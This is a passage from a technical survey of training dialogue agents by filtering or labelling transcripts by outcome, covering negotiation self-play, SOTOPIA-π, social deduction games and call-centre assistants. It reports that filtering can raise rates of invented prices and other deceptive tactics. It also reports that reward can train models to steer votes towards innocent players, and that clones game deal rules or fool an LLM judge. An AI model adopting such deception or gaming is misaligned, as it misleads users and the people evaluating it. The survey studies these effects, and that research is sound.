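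Qin and Springenberg illustrate the problem with two levers, one that pays out half the time and one that always does. A player who picks at random succeeds 75% of the time. A model trained on that player's successful pulls chooses the better lever two thirds of the time and succeeds 83% of the time, when it could have succeeded every time. They attribute the shortfall to the discarded failures. Discarding failures removes the same information from the buyers' transcripts. Honest buyers outnumber inventors by 320 to 120 in the 440 kept conversations, and without the 560 deleted ones there is no way to tell that invention worked more often.

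Their remedy gives more weight to kept examples that the current model is more likely to produce than the demonstrators were. In the lever problem, this makes the model choose the better lever every time. They cap the weights because a few examples can otherwise dominate training. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, a model trained this way on 1,000 selected solutions scored 66.7%, against 56.7% with ordinary fine-tuning on the same solutions. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* finds that a related scheme, which weights examples by the model's own token probabilities, also gives a tighter bound but is unstable on some tasks.

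Training a model directly to make failed conversations less likely can wreck its other behaviour. The log-probability of a failure has no lower limit, so the model can keep improving its training score by pushing the probability towards zero. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes deleting the failures as a simple way to avoid this collapse. A model trained only on the remaining conversations stays near its data and soon needs fresh conversations to improve further.

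In **rejection fine-tuning**, a model produces several attempts, and the researcher keeps those with the best outcomes and trains the model to imitate them. Two well-known methods repeat this cycle. STaR (2022) is meant to improve a model's reasoning, and ReST (2023) trains on progressively better examples. *Agent Q* (2024), which trains agents to act on websites, used such methods mostly as baselines because they tend to do worse than standard reinforcement learning. Such methods are still common. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that carry out research tasks, lists two main ways to build their fine-tuning data: collecting a stronger model's correct attempts, and repeatedly training a model on its own output. Developers often do this fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

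### Ten rounds of Deal or No Deal

Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, applied repeated filtering to a negotiation game, Deal or No Deal. They used GPT-3.5, which was already well behind the best models at the time. In each round, two copies of the model played 500 games, with instructions but no example dialogues. Each game produced two records, one from each player's side. Liao and colleagues kept the records in which the player scored above the round's average, fine-tuned the model on them, and used the new model in the next round.

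They ran up to ten rounds on different versions of the game. In the original, each player receives only their own score, up to 10. In the cooperative version, both receive the sum of the two scores, up to 19. To see whether the gains carried over to play with humans, they also collected 1,175 games between the models and paid volunteers.

| Measure | Original game | Cooperative game |
|---|---|---|
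| Average score against a copy of itself | 0.4 → 5.8 | 0.7 → 12.1 |
| Average score with people | 0.8 → 4.9 | 4.6 → 11.6 |
| Agreement rate against a copy of itself | 6.8% → 96.4% | 6.8% → 91.0% |
| Agreement rate with people | 13.3% → 76.5% | 32.7% → 64.0% |

Most of the gain came from reaching agreements more often. At first the model invented items, contradicted itself and filled in forms wrongly, so only about 34 of 500 games ended in a deal. The average score in the original game was 0.4, so the first filter kept any game that scored even one point. It therefore selected for completing a game, regardless of how well the model bargained. When the model played against a copy of itself, its score divided by the agreement rate was roughly 6 points per completed game, both before and after training.

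The games with people show the same pattern. In the original version, the correlation between the number of training rounds and the score was 0.29 over all games, but −0.04 among games that ended in agreement. After ten rounds, only 49% of these games ended in a split that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. Liao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to follow the rules and keep its facts straight, rather than to negotiate better. The share of messages that misstated a value, proposed an impossible split or contradicted an agreement fell from 27% to 6% in the original game, as the formula predicts for behaviour that tends to ruin deals.

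In the strictly competitive version, each player's score is their own points minus the other's. Few games gave either player a positive score, so Liao and colleagues also kept games that ended in a valid deal with a score of zero. The model learned to enter what its opponent should get instead of what it should get itself. When both copies make this mistake, their entries still add up to the whole pool and the deal counts. A person doesn't make the same mistake, and in early trials about 95% of games with people ended without agreement. Filtering didn't remove the habit because it selects only for success against the counterparts in the recordings, which here were copies of the model.

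The method also needs some successes to begin with. Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, scored above zero too rarely to improve in the first round. Good demonstrations can make up for a lack of early successes. GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 300 human games that had scored points averaged 4.8 in games with people, almost as much as after ten rounds without human data. Two rounds of filtered self-play then raised this average to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5.

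Bergemann and colleagues found a different trade-off with stronger models in 2026. Imitation roughly doubled their bargaining models' share of the available gains but led to fewer deals. The reinforcement learning that followed brought the number of deals back up but lost some of the increase in share. They attribute the conflict to a reward that did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a losing deal. How researchers define success therefore matters as much as how often they filter.

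### Where to draw the line

Keeping only successful conversations can make a tactic more or less common, depending on how success is defined. Suppose the inventors reach a deal in 70% of conversations and the others in 80%, because some sellers resent the claim and leave. If success means any deal, the inventors' share of the conversations falls from 20% to 17.9% after filtering. If success means paying no more than the target, and the rates are 60% and 40% as before, their share rises to 27.3%.

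A high threshold also favours risky tactics. Suppose 800 buyers haggle steadily and always score 0.6 on the price formula. Another 200 threaten to walk away, and they score 1 in 30% of cases and get no deal in the rest, so they average 0.3. If the researcher keeps only scores above 0.9, every kept conversation contains the threat, and the clone averages 0.3, compared with 0.54 for all the demonstrators. Under the two assumptions above, and if a tactic works as well for the clone as for the demonstrators, filtering cannot lower the rate of passing the threshold, but it can lower the average score. Weighting transcripts by score instead would avoid this, because the threat would get less weight than steady haggling.

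How strict the filter should be depends on how much the recordings vary in quality. Qin and Springenberg list results for simulated walking robots trained on recordings of very uneven quality. Imitating only the best tenth raised one robot's score from 18.1 to 75.9 and another's from 26.0 to 62.5, but a third's by only 4 points. Strict filtering failed in a simulated kitchen, where a robot has to handle several objects in order. Training on all the complete demonstrations gave a score of 62.5, but training on a small top slice gave 28.9, because too few examples remained.

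When tasks differ in difficulty, filtering also skews the training data toward the easy ones. Suppose half the recorded conversations concern easy sales, of which 80% succeed, and half concern hard ones, of which 10% succeed. If the same threshold is applied to both, hard sales make up 11% of the filtered data instead of 50%, so the clone trains on few examples of the sales that require the most training.

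Keeping only successful conversations can also make a useless tactic look effective. Suppose buyers invent prices in 30% of easy sales and 10% of hard ones, and the lie never affects the result. Because easy sales succeed more often, the share of conversations containing the lie still rises from 20% to 27.8% after filtering. An ideal clone would learn the right proportion for each kind of sale, because it sees which item is on sale. A clone that cannot tell easy sales from hard ones would lie more often than the demonstrators did.

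*SOTOPIA-π* reports this difficulty in role-play. A ReST-style threshold needed careful tuning, brought little improvement and did not suit tasks of varying difficulty. The researchers instead ranked the conversations within each task and, for self-training, kept the best 20%. This keeps every task in the data, but when all ten attempts at a task go badly, the model still learns from the two least bad.

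They also balanced the two sides by keeping each character's two best performances in every task for imitation. They added a lower-ranked pair only if both characters' scores passed a minimum based on the average for the task and the average overall. Without such a rule, the character with the easier goal would supply most of the examples. In Werewolf, if the werewolves usually won, keeping only the winners' turns would leave mostly werewolf play, and with it more examples of deception.

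Every filter removes some variety, and repeated filtering can eliminate it. For a single choice, the increase in the success rate from one round equals the variance of the success rates across the demonstrators' choices, divided by the average success rate. When nearly every conversation uses the same tactic, the variance approaches zero and improvement stops, even if there is a better tactic that the model no longer tries. Rare tactics may also disappear by chance. If only 2 of 1,000 conversations use a tactic that succeeds 60% of the time, there is a 16% chance that both fail and the filter removes the tactic entirely.

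Liao and colleagues saw the dialogues in the original game become shorter and use fewer distinct words over the rounds. In the cooperative game, where players benefit from sharing information, the dialogues grew longer and the vocabulary did not shrink. A narrower clone may be good enough for the task, but it leaves any later reinforcement learning with fewer moves to reward. A better clone is also not always a better starting point. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* finds that a model that looks stronger after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can end up weaker after reinforcement learning than one that initially looked worse.

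### Keeping the failures

A failed negotiation may contain nine sensible turns and one blunder, and filtering discards all ten. **Outcome-conditioned training** instead keeps every transcript and labels it by outcome. When the agent is in use, it is given the label for success. The model learns the language and facts of the domain from all the transcripts, and also learns how the turns in successful conversations differ from those in failed ones.

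In the ideal case, asking for success gives the same policy as training only on successful conversations, because both reproduce the demonstrators' turns in those conversations. The clone with the 1,000 buyers would invent prices 27.3% of the time when asked for success and 14.3% of the time when asked for failure (80 of the 560 failed conversations contain an invention). Labelling conversations by outcome therefore does not remove a dishonest tactic that works. Any advantage over filtering has to come from learning more from the same recordings.

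Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared filtering with outcome-conditioned training, though on general text and code rather than dialogue. They trained small models from scratch to avoid offensive language, personal information or badly formatted code. For outcome-conditioned training, they put a "good" or "bad" mark before each sentence or line. For filtering, they deleted whole documents with poor average scores.

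Marking cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was the best or second-best method at avoiding unwanted content on all three tasks, and it beat marking on code formatting. But on two of the tasks it did the most damage to the model's general ability, measured by how far its predictions diverged from those of a much larger model. Reward-weighted regression reduced unwanted content only slightly and clearly reduced ability. The comparison favours marking, but the marks were finer-grained than the filter, whereas a win or a loss gives only one mark for an entire conversation.

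Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Failure*, tested the effect of marking each whole attempt as a success or failure. They had GPT-3.5 solve school mathematics problems with a calculator, then trained smaller models on the records. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 successful attempts alone averaged 55.9% on four tests. Adding 10,000 failed attempts without marks raised this to 63.4%, and marking them raised it to 64.6%, so most of the improvement came from having more examples. With a larger model and more successes, adding unmarked failures lowered the average from 70.8% to 69.1%, while adding marked ones raised it slightly to 71.3%.

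The model picked up some of the faults in the failed attempts even when they were marked as failures. On one test, the model trained on successes called the calculator incorrectly in 3.6% of cases. The rate was 10.5% with unmarked failures and 7.9% with marked ones, even though the researchers asked only for correct solutions. The model learned both better reasoning and worse tool use from the failed attempts. When the failures came from a weaker model, the average dropped to 52.7%, below the result with no failures at all.

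Marking the examples with two random strings worked as well as marking them "correctly" and "incorrectly", so the marks seem to help by separating the two groups rather than by what they mean. On questions that require combining several facts, marking near misses and clear misses separately gave better results than using a single mark for all failures.

Song, Yin and colleagues, in *Trial and Error*, take failures from a different source, the agent's own attempts at the tasks after its first training. They use these failures in the next stage of training. As with DAgger, the records then cover situations that the agent itself gets into.

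All of these methods still judge a conversation as a whole. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, criticise giving every utterance the same reward for reaching the goal. They use reinforcement learning in which an LLM judge estimates progress towards the goal before and after each response, and the reward is based on the difference. When the judge's estimates differ little between possible responses, the reward depends instead on how well each one follows the agent's planned strategy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 7.3% higher on goal completion in SOTOPIA than GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model from 2024. Scoring each turn could give credit to sensible turns in a failed negotiation. But it could also reward an invented $180 more directly than filtering does, if the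 judge predicts that the seller is about to give in.

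## Skills copied from strong speakers

We can calculate which tactics filtering makes more common, but not whether the clone can use them well. In experiments, clones readily learn a strong speaker's message format, coherence and common moves. These skills often don't carry over to new kinds of task, and the training can even make a model worse at those tasks.

### A small model imitates GPT-4

In *SOTOPIA-π*, Wang and colleagues tried to teach Mistral-7B the social skills of GPT-4, which then had the highest scores in the SOTOPIA role-play environment. Both models are long out of date, so the differences between training methods matter more here than the scores.

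GPT-4 first wrote new situations from short prompts. For example, it turned "Travel without food" into a road trip through a remote area, where one friend wants to press on and forage and the other wants to turn back or find a town. Each round of training used 100 situations, none of which appeared in the later tests. Two copies of GPT-4 acted out each situation ten times, with a different pair of characters each time. GPT-4 then scored how well each character achieved their goal.

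The filter keeps each character's two best performances in every situation, so it may keep only one side of a conversation. If the first character did best in conversations 4 and 5, and the second in 5 and 6, the training data includes both characters' turns from conversation 5, but only the first character's turns from 4 and only the second's from 6.

The minimum score for adding a lower-ranked pair is the lower of the situation's average and the average over all situations. At least 400 of the 2,000 performances are therefore kept, and probably many more, because an ordinary performance can meet the minimum. The clone learned from GPT-4's usual behaviour with many of the weaker attempts removed, rather than from a few outstanding conversations.

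Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Mistral-7B. The self-trained model learned from the best fifth of its own conversations, and the clone learned from GPT-4's. They made the third version, the retrained clone, by letting the clone talk to itself and training it further on the best fifth of those conversations. Each model then played the 90 SOTOPIA test situations with GPT-3.5 as its counterpart. The table gives the average goal scores for all the situations and for the 14 that SOTOPIA classes as hard.

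| Model | All tasks, GPT-4 as judge | Hard tasks, GPT-4 as judge | Hard tasks, human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 5.07 | 3.25 | 2.89 |
| Self-trained model | 5.83 | 3.96 | 3.32 |
| Clone of GPT-4 | 7.27 | 4.82 | 3.55 |
| Retrained clone | 7.62 | 5.71 | 4.29 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.45 | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| GPT-4 | 7.62 | 5.89 | 5.25 |

According to the judge, imitating GPT-4 closed 86% of the gap between Mistral-7B and GPT-4 on all tasks, while self-training closed only 30%. This would make sense if Mistral-7B rarely made GPT-4's better moves by itself, because filtering a model's own conversations cannot add moves it never makes. The order of the two stages also mattered. The model scored 3.92 on the hard tasks when it was self-trained first and then imitated GPT-4, below the 4.82 from imitation alone.

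The second stage probably helped less than it appears to from the table. The hard-task columns cover only 28 conversations per model. In a larger set of 140 conversations on the same tasks, the judge gave the clone 5.25 and the retrained clone 5.34, compared with 5.92 for GPT-4.

### Where human raters disagreed with the judge

Human raters scored the 28 conversations without knowing which character the trained model was playing. The judge's goal scores were higher than the raters' for every model, and the difference grew with training, from 0.36 points for Mistral-7B before training to 1.27 for the clone and 1.42 for the retrained clone. For GPT-4 itself, the difference was 0.64. The correlation between the judge's scores and the raters' was 0.76 for the untrained model and 0.58 for the retrained clone.

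GPT-4 selected the training conversations and also graded the test. If it consistently overrated some habit, it would have selected more conversations with that habit and then given the clone higher scores for showing it. The clone may also have picked up GPT-4's way of talking without the skill behind it. Wang and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations, but they concluded that researchers should not rely on GPT-4's ratings alone to train or test such models.

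The human scores for reaching goals are uncertain. If the retrained clone and GPT-4 were equally good at reaching their goals, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one about one time in five (p = 0.21). The retrained clone's gain over untrained Mistral-7B also narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06). Raters saw clearer gains in manner. The retrained clone scored significantly higher than the untrained model on believability (by 2.05 points), relationships (1.91) and following social rules (1.11).

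Human raters scored how well the counterpart, GPT-3.5, achieved its own goals in the same conversations. These scores also suggest that a speaker's manner was easier to copy than their effectiveness.

| Model talking to GPT-3.5 | Model's goal score | GPT-3.5's goal score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 2.89 | 2.98 |
| Clone of GPT-4 | 3.55 | 4.86 |
| Retrained clone | 4.29 | 5.55 |
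| GPT-4 | 5.25 | 3.64 |

GPT-4 outscored its counterpart by 1.61 points, while the retrained clone scored 1.26 points below its counterpart. Wang and colleagues take the counterpart's rising scores as a sign that more conversations ended with both sides satisfied. That is a social skill, but not the one that put GPT-4 ahead. The clone seems to have learned how to reach an agreement better than how to press its own case, though the comparison rests on only 28 conversations per model.

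In another task, the characters had to share a secret without revealing that it was their own. GPT-4 did this by attributing the secret to a friend or to a story it had heard. Across ten pairs of characters, the clone usually didn't mention the secret, and when it did, it admitted the secret was its own. Attributing a secret to someone else may have been rare in the training conversations, or the clone may not have learned when to do it.

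### One violent scenario

Wang and colleagues also report that their training made the model safer. Their evidence comes from a single scenario in which one character wants to injure a third person and the other wants to prevent violence. Each model played each role in nine conversations. Wang and colleagues recorded whether the would-be attacker said it intended to injure someone and counted how many words it used from a fixed list of toxic words.

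| Model playing the attacker | Stated intention to injure | Average number of toxic words |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 100% | 3.6 |
| Self-trained model | 100% | 5.5 |
| Clone of GPT-4 | 100% | 7.5 |
| Retrained clone | 44% | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 44% | 0.3 |

The clone imitated GPT-4 but did not pick up its restraint. It stated the violent intention every time and used twice as many toxic words as the untrained model. The training situations covered negotiation, collaboration and competition, which probably gave GPT-4 few occasions to hold back from violence. Only the retrained clone came close to GPT-4's figures, and it is unclear why a second stage of training that selected for reaching goals would have this effect.

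The untrained model's results are hard to use as a baseline because it barely took part. Wang and colleagues counted a model as engaged if the conversation lasted more than four turns and the model was inactive in less than half of its own turns. As the attacker, the untrained model was engaged in two of nine conversations (22%). In their text, they apply the injury rates to engaged conversations. If so, the untrained model's 100% means two conversations and the retrained clone's 44% means four, so training increased the number of threats. If the rates cover all nine conversations instead, the number fell from nine to four. A model that drops out early also has less opportunity to use toxic words, which may explain part of the clone's increase, but not the retrained clone's low figure.

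In the peacemaker's role, the clone persuaded the attacker to give up the plan in 100% of conversations, compared with 11% for the untrained model and 89% for GPT-4. It also proposed an average of 2.2 alternatives, compared with 1.2 for GPT-4. But the same clone always pursued violence when its character wanted it, so it seems to have become better at pursuing whatever goal it was given rather than safer.

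### Learning to hold out for a better price

Price bargaining measures skill more reliably because it doesn't need a judge. Bergemann and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on bargaining conversations between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 whose instructions included negotiation strategies. The researchers call these conversations filtered, but the preparation steps they list don't include selection by outcome. The results are therefore better evidence about imitating a strong bargainer than about choosing its best deals.

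They tested each model on 400 items for which some price would benefit both sides. The table shows the results against GPT-4.1 before and after imitation. The last column is the product of the first two, so a failed negotiation counts as zero.

| Model and role | Share of the gains when a deal was made | Deals made | Share over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, buyer | 22% → 41% | 70% → 86% | 16% → 35% |
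| 8 billion, seller | 33% → 61% | 80% → 70% | 26% → 43% |
| 14 billion, buyer | 23% → 45% | 97% → 72% | 23% → 32% |
| 14 billion, seller | 39% → 58% | 97% → 49% | 38% → 29% |

All four got better terms when they reached a deal, but the larger model became a worse seller overall because it lost half its possible sales. The smaller buyer, which had been the weakest of the four, improved on both measures. Bergemann and colleagues think imitation may have taught it to negotiate coherently. The models that could already bargain mainly became choosier about which deals they accepted.

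A negotiator can bargain hard without losing this many deals. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament of five stronger models, OpenAI's o3 opened as a seller at about three times its minimum price and then made large concessions. It took 77% of the available gains and closed 96% of the possible deals. The clones learned to ask for more, but not how to reach a deal after doing so.

The clones bargained more evenly across prices, which helped most on cheap items. Against o3-mini, which did not appear in training, the smaller model's share as a buyer rose from 2% to 32% on the cheapest fifth of the items. Imitation also taught the smaller model to stay within its own price limits. In another 400 cases, the buyer's maximum was below the seller's minimum, so any deal meant a loss for someone. As a seller, the smaller model accepted a losing deal in 4% of these cases before imitation and in no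 more than 0.5% afterward.

The reinforcement learning that followed undid most of this, bringing every model's share per deal back to within five percentage points of where it started. The smaller seller again accepted losing deals in 4% of cases against GPT-4.1 and 6.5% against o3-mini. Later training with a poorly designed reward can therefore remove a skill, even when a clone has learned it well enough to use it on new items and opponents.

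### New games and general ability

A different item or opponent is only a small departure from the training conversations. Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) tested a larger departure in *Playpen* by training models on some word games and testing them on others. In Taboo, one of the training games, one player describes a word without using certain related words, and the other tries to guess it. They collected games played by many language models and kept about 7,000 successful ones. They then fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, on the players' turns.

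Horst and colleagues trained models on seven games, then tested them on new rounds of those games and on eight others, including Codenames and several that involve navigating a map. The game score combines how often a model finishes a game without breaking the rules and how well it plays in those games. They also ran standard tests of general ability.

| Test | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
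|---|---|---|
| New rounds of the seven training games | 19.4 → 40.1 | 37.2 → 53.6 |
| Eight other games | 24.6 → 22.5 | 47.4 → 54.4 |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 41.9 → 30.0 | 60.6 → 44.9 |
| Following instructions | 76.9 → 67.3 | 85.2 → 79.4 |

The smaller model learned more than the format of the training games. The proportion it finished properly rose from 59% to 70%, but the quality of its play rose much more, from 33 to 57 points. On the other games, it finished slightly fewer and played about as well as before. The larger model did improve on those games, so a capable enough model can apply some of what it copies to other games. Both models got clearly worse at general knowledge and instruction following. Horst and colleagues think the imitating models overfitted to the rules and formats of the training games. They had already shortened the training from 1,100 steps to 700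 because the longer run generalised less well.

Wang and colleagues found much smaller losses on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Mistral-7B scored 49.2% before training, the clone 47.5% and the retrained clone 48.6%. The self-trained model fell further, to 43.5%. They concluded that social training need not damage general knowledge, which holds for their retrained clone but not for the models in *Playpen*. It is unclear why the results differ, because the two studies used different models, tasks and tests. Lower scores may also reflect badly formatted answers rather than forgotten facts, because Wang and colleagues substituted a random answer when they could find no answer choice in a response.

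Horst and colleagues also trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. It scored 24.9 on the training games, far below the clone's 40.1, but 33.9 on the other games, and its general abilities hardly changed. When they applied reinforcement learning to the clone, its score on the training games fell to 24.3, but its score on the other games rose to 31.8 and its general knowledge score recovered to 42.8. As in the bargaining study, reinforcement learning removed much of what imitation had taught, but here it also repaired the damage imitation had done. They lacked the resources to run this comparison on the larger model, whose clone had already improved on unfamiliar games.

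### Human experts in a call centre

Unlike the earlier examples, which learned from language models, the assistant in *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) learned from technical support workers at a large American software company. Its developer fine-tuned GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, on the workers' chats with customers, labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took. The developer kept both successful and unsuccessful chats but gave extra weight to those of the best workers. It then trained the model further to prefer replies that showed empathy, pointed to suitable technical documents and avoided unprofessional language.

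The assistant suggests replies during a chat, and the worker decides whether to use them. It learned that phrases such as "Happy to help you get this fixed asap" tend to go with good outcomes. Because the company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare workers who had it with workers who did not yet have it. Their data cover 5,172 workers.

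Workers solved 15% more problems per hour on average. The least skilled fifth solved 36% more, while the most skilled showed no significant change. New workers with the assistant did as well after two months as workers without it did after more than six. The least skilled also began to write more like the most skilled. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, though changes in the topics of the chats could have affected these scores. When the software failed, workers who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned some of the experts' habits themselves, though failures were rare.

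Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide good evidence that an assistant trained on human conversations can help beginners, but weaker evidence about outcome labels. They compared workers with and without the assistant, and did not test a second assistant trained on the same chats without labels or extra weight for the best workers. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from GPT-3's general ability, the further training or the links to technical documents.

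The assistant's usefulness also depended on how often a problem occurred in the training data. It shortened chats by about 10% for the most common topics, where workers already knew the answers, by 14% for moderately rare ones, and by 11% for the rarest. It made no suggestion when it had too few examples to learn from.

With the assistant, the best workers solved slightly fewer problems and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant distracted them, or that they accepted adequate suggestions instead of writing better replies. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, found a similar pattern in a randomised experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, whose assistant drafts a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat. Weaker workers gained the most, while the top fifth received lower ratings and more of their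 customers came back with the same problem. These top workers used the suggestions less than others did, so too much trust is an unlikely cause. When they did use the assistant, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly later in the conversation.

Across all workers at Alibaba, the assistant made chats faster and raised customers' ratings, but it did not significantly change how many customers returned with the same problem within three days. Ni and colleagues conclude that it improved the conversation without improving the solution. A company would count this as a success if it labelled its transcripts by customer rating, but would see no improvement if it labelled them by repeat contacts.

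## What an outcome label credits besides skill

Other outcome labels can mislead in the same way as Alibaba's customer ratings. A buyer can get a good price because the seller was desperate, and an airline agent can cancel the right booking without checking that the rules allow it. Filtering by outcome keeps both conversations, and the clone learns from every turn the agent took in them.

### Lucky results

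Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a game much like Qin and Springenberg's two levers, but with heavy losses. A player picks at random among two gambles and a safe option that always pays 1. One of the gambles also pays 1 half the time, but it loses so much the rest of the time that it averages −2.5. A clone trained only on the attempts that paid exactly 1 again makes the better choice two thirds of the time. It takes this gamble the rest of the time, so it averages

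> ⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

Always taking the safe option would give 1. Collecting more attempts doesn't help.

Paster and colleagues studied outcome-conditioned training, which ideally gives the same policy as filtering. They prove that an agent trained this way reliably reaches its target score only if the environment responds in the selected attempts just as it does in all attempts. The gamble fails this condition because it always won in the attempts that paid 1. Negotiation transcripts fail it too, since sellers give in to "$165 is my limit" more often in transcripts of buyers who paid little than sellers in general do. Paster and colleagues name conversation as one of the real-world tasks with this kind of randomness.

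Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, arrive at the same reweighting formula as the one for filtering and show how a common bad habit can survive it. Suppose 10% of buyers ask about the seller's deadline, which leads to a good price 90% of the time. The other 90% repeat their offer, which works 10% of the time. Among 1,000 conversations, 90 of each kind succeed. A clone trained on the successful conversations asks about the deadline only half the time and succeeds in 50% of its own, whereas always asking would succeed in 90%. A second round of filtering, on the clone's own conversations, would raise the better tactic's share to 90% if the success rates hold.

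The problem disappears when every action always has the same effect. An agent asked for the best possible score then acts optimally, provided the recordings include that score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues find much the same result when an agent imitates only the top-scoring attempts.

Paster and colleagues propose a remedy called ESPER, which sorts attempts into groups and replaces each attempt's score with its group's average. It learns the groups so that knowing an attempt's group does not help predict the environment's next response. The groups then reflect what the agent did rather than how lucky it was. In the gambling game, ESPER reached the maximum score of 1.0, while an agent given ordinary target scores got −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, ESPER scored 0.81 and the other agent 0.57. However, ESPER needs a fairly good model of how the environment responds,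 and a human conversation partner is much harder to model than a puzzle.

### Easy counterparts

Averaging doesn't help when the demonstrators used one tactic mostly on easy counterparts. Suppose a researcher pools two batches of 500 bargaining conversations. In one batch, compliant sellers face buyers who mostly threaten to walk away. In the other, stubborn sellers face buyers who mostly point out a defect. Before the buyer chooses a tactic, nothing in the conversation shows whether the seller is compliant or stubborn.

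| Buyer's tactic | Success with compliant sellers | Success with stubborn sellers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threaten to leave | 320 of 400 (80%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 340 of 500 (68%) |
| Point out a defect | 90 of 100 (90%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 210 of 500 (42%) |

Pointing out a defect works better with both kinds of seller, but the threat has the higher overall success rate because the demonstrators mostly used it on compliant sellers. Filtering raises the threat's share from 50% to 62% (340 of 550). If the clone then meets both kinds of seller equally often, the threat works less well than it did for the demonstrators, and the clone succeeds 53.8% of the time, compared with 55% for a clone of all 1,000 transcripts.

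A researcher who knows which batch each transcript came from can fix this by filtering each batch separately and giving the two equal weight in training. Filtering lowers the threat's share from 80% to 78% in the first batch and from 20% to 14% in the second, so its overall share falls to 46%.

When a program plays the sellers, the researcher can also try both tactics on the same mix of sellers. Here the threat would succeed 50% of the time and pointing out a defect 60%. A single conversation with each tactic is a poor test, because when only one of the two succeeds, it is the threat 40% of the time. If the researcher instead compares success rates over 100 conversations with each tactic, the threat comes out ahead only about 7% of the time.

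Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) tested sellers in this way in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* They trained the sellers by reinforcement learning against two OpenAI models, then ran every seller through the same 1,152 negotiations, half against a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, and half against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. One small seller, trained with an unusually high learning rate, scored 0.050 points higher than its untrained version on a scale from −0.3 to 1. But it scored 0.175 points higher against the OpenAI buyer than against the Anthropic one, while the other versions of the same model had gaps of 0.032 to 0.079.

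The seller therefore improved mostly against the buyer most closely related to its training partners, although one test buyer per company is too few to be sure why. More than 90% of this seller's messages also contained stray fragments of the code it used to submit offers. The combined score improved, and a researcher who looked only at that score would have missed both findings.

### Blunders in won games

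Even when the comparison between conversations is fair, each conversation gets one label for all its turns. Suppose villagers in Werewolf win 50% of games in which one of them makes a careless accusation on the first day, and 60% of the rest. If such an accusation occurs in 30% of all games, it still occurs in 26% of the won ones. Filtering for wins removes a mistake quickly only if the mistake usually leads to a loss.

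Suppose one buyer opens well but gives in too early, while another opens badly but holds firm. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that selecting transcripts by final score cannot, in general, combine the good half of one with the good half of the other, even with unlimited data. The researcher needs a transcript that is good throughout, and the number of transcripts it takes to find one can grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. If a buyer gets each of ten turns right half the time, only one transcript in 1,024 is right from start to finish.

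Hidden-role games show how hard it is to learn from outcome labels, because the result depends on several players. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on six of these games. The model controlled one player, in varying roles, and received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. Fixed language models controlled the other players.

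The average reward in Werewolf reached 0.88 during training but ended at 0.38. In Avalon, where a hidden evil team tries to make the group's missions fail, it rose only from 0.23 to 0.39. Secret Hitler had the best results, ending at 0.63. Its elections and policies give players relatively clear evidence about who is on which side. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor results to the many causes behind each win, including other players' mistakes and chance.

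Results from one role in Avalon support their explanation. If the evil team loses the missions, its Assassin can still win the game by correctly naming the player who is secretly Merlin. When the model always played the Assassin, the same reward produced a clear and lasting improvement, presumably because so much of the result depended on one guess. The model's messages also became shorter, and it mostly agreed with the other players until the final guess.

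More specific rewards worked better. When Zhang and colleagues rewarded correct guesses about which team each Avalon player belonged to, one model's accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%. To reward influence, they had the other players vote on a proposed team before and after reading the model's message. The reward depended on the final vote and on how many votes the message had shifted. This removes much of the luck, because the same players vote both times in the same situation. Across five models, the vote went the intended way 11 to 21 percentage points more often after training.

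They then trained a model to play all the villagers in Werewolf, rewarding it for guessing roles and coordinating votes rather than for winning. In the six-player game, the villagers' win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100%. The model now controlled a whole team, so this result can't be directly compared with the earlier training.

Rewarding influence also has risks. In another task, Zhang and colleagues rewarded a werewolf's ally for steering votes towards an innocent player, and the models got better at that too. Trying to persuade others can also hurt the honest side. When they instructed one untrained model to plan how to influence the other players, the villagers' win rate fell from 21% to 12%. When they also told it to keep track of who the werewolves might be, the win rate rose to 34%.

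### Won games or correct votes

In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what a clone learns from won games in a version of Among Us that they built in Minecraft. Two imposters try to kill six crewmates without being caught. The crewmates win by finishing their assigned tasks or by voting out both imposters.

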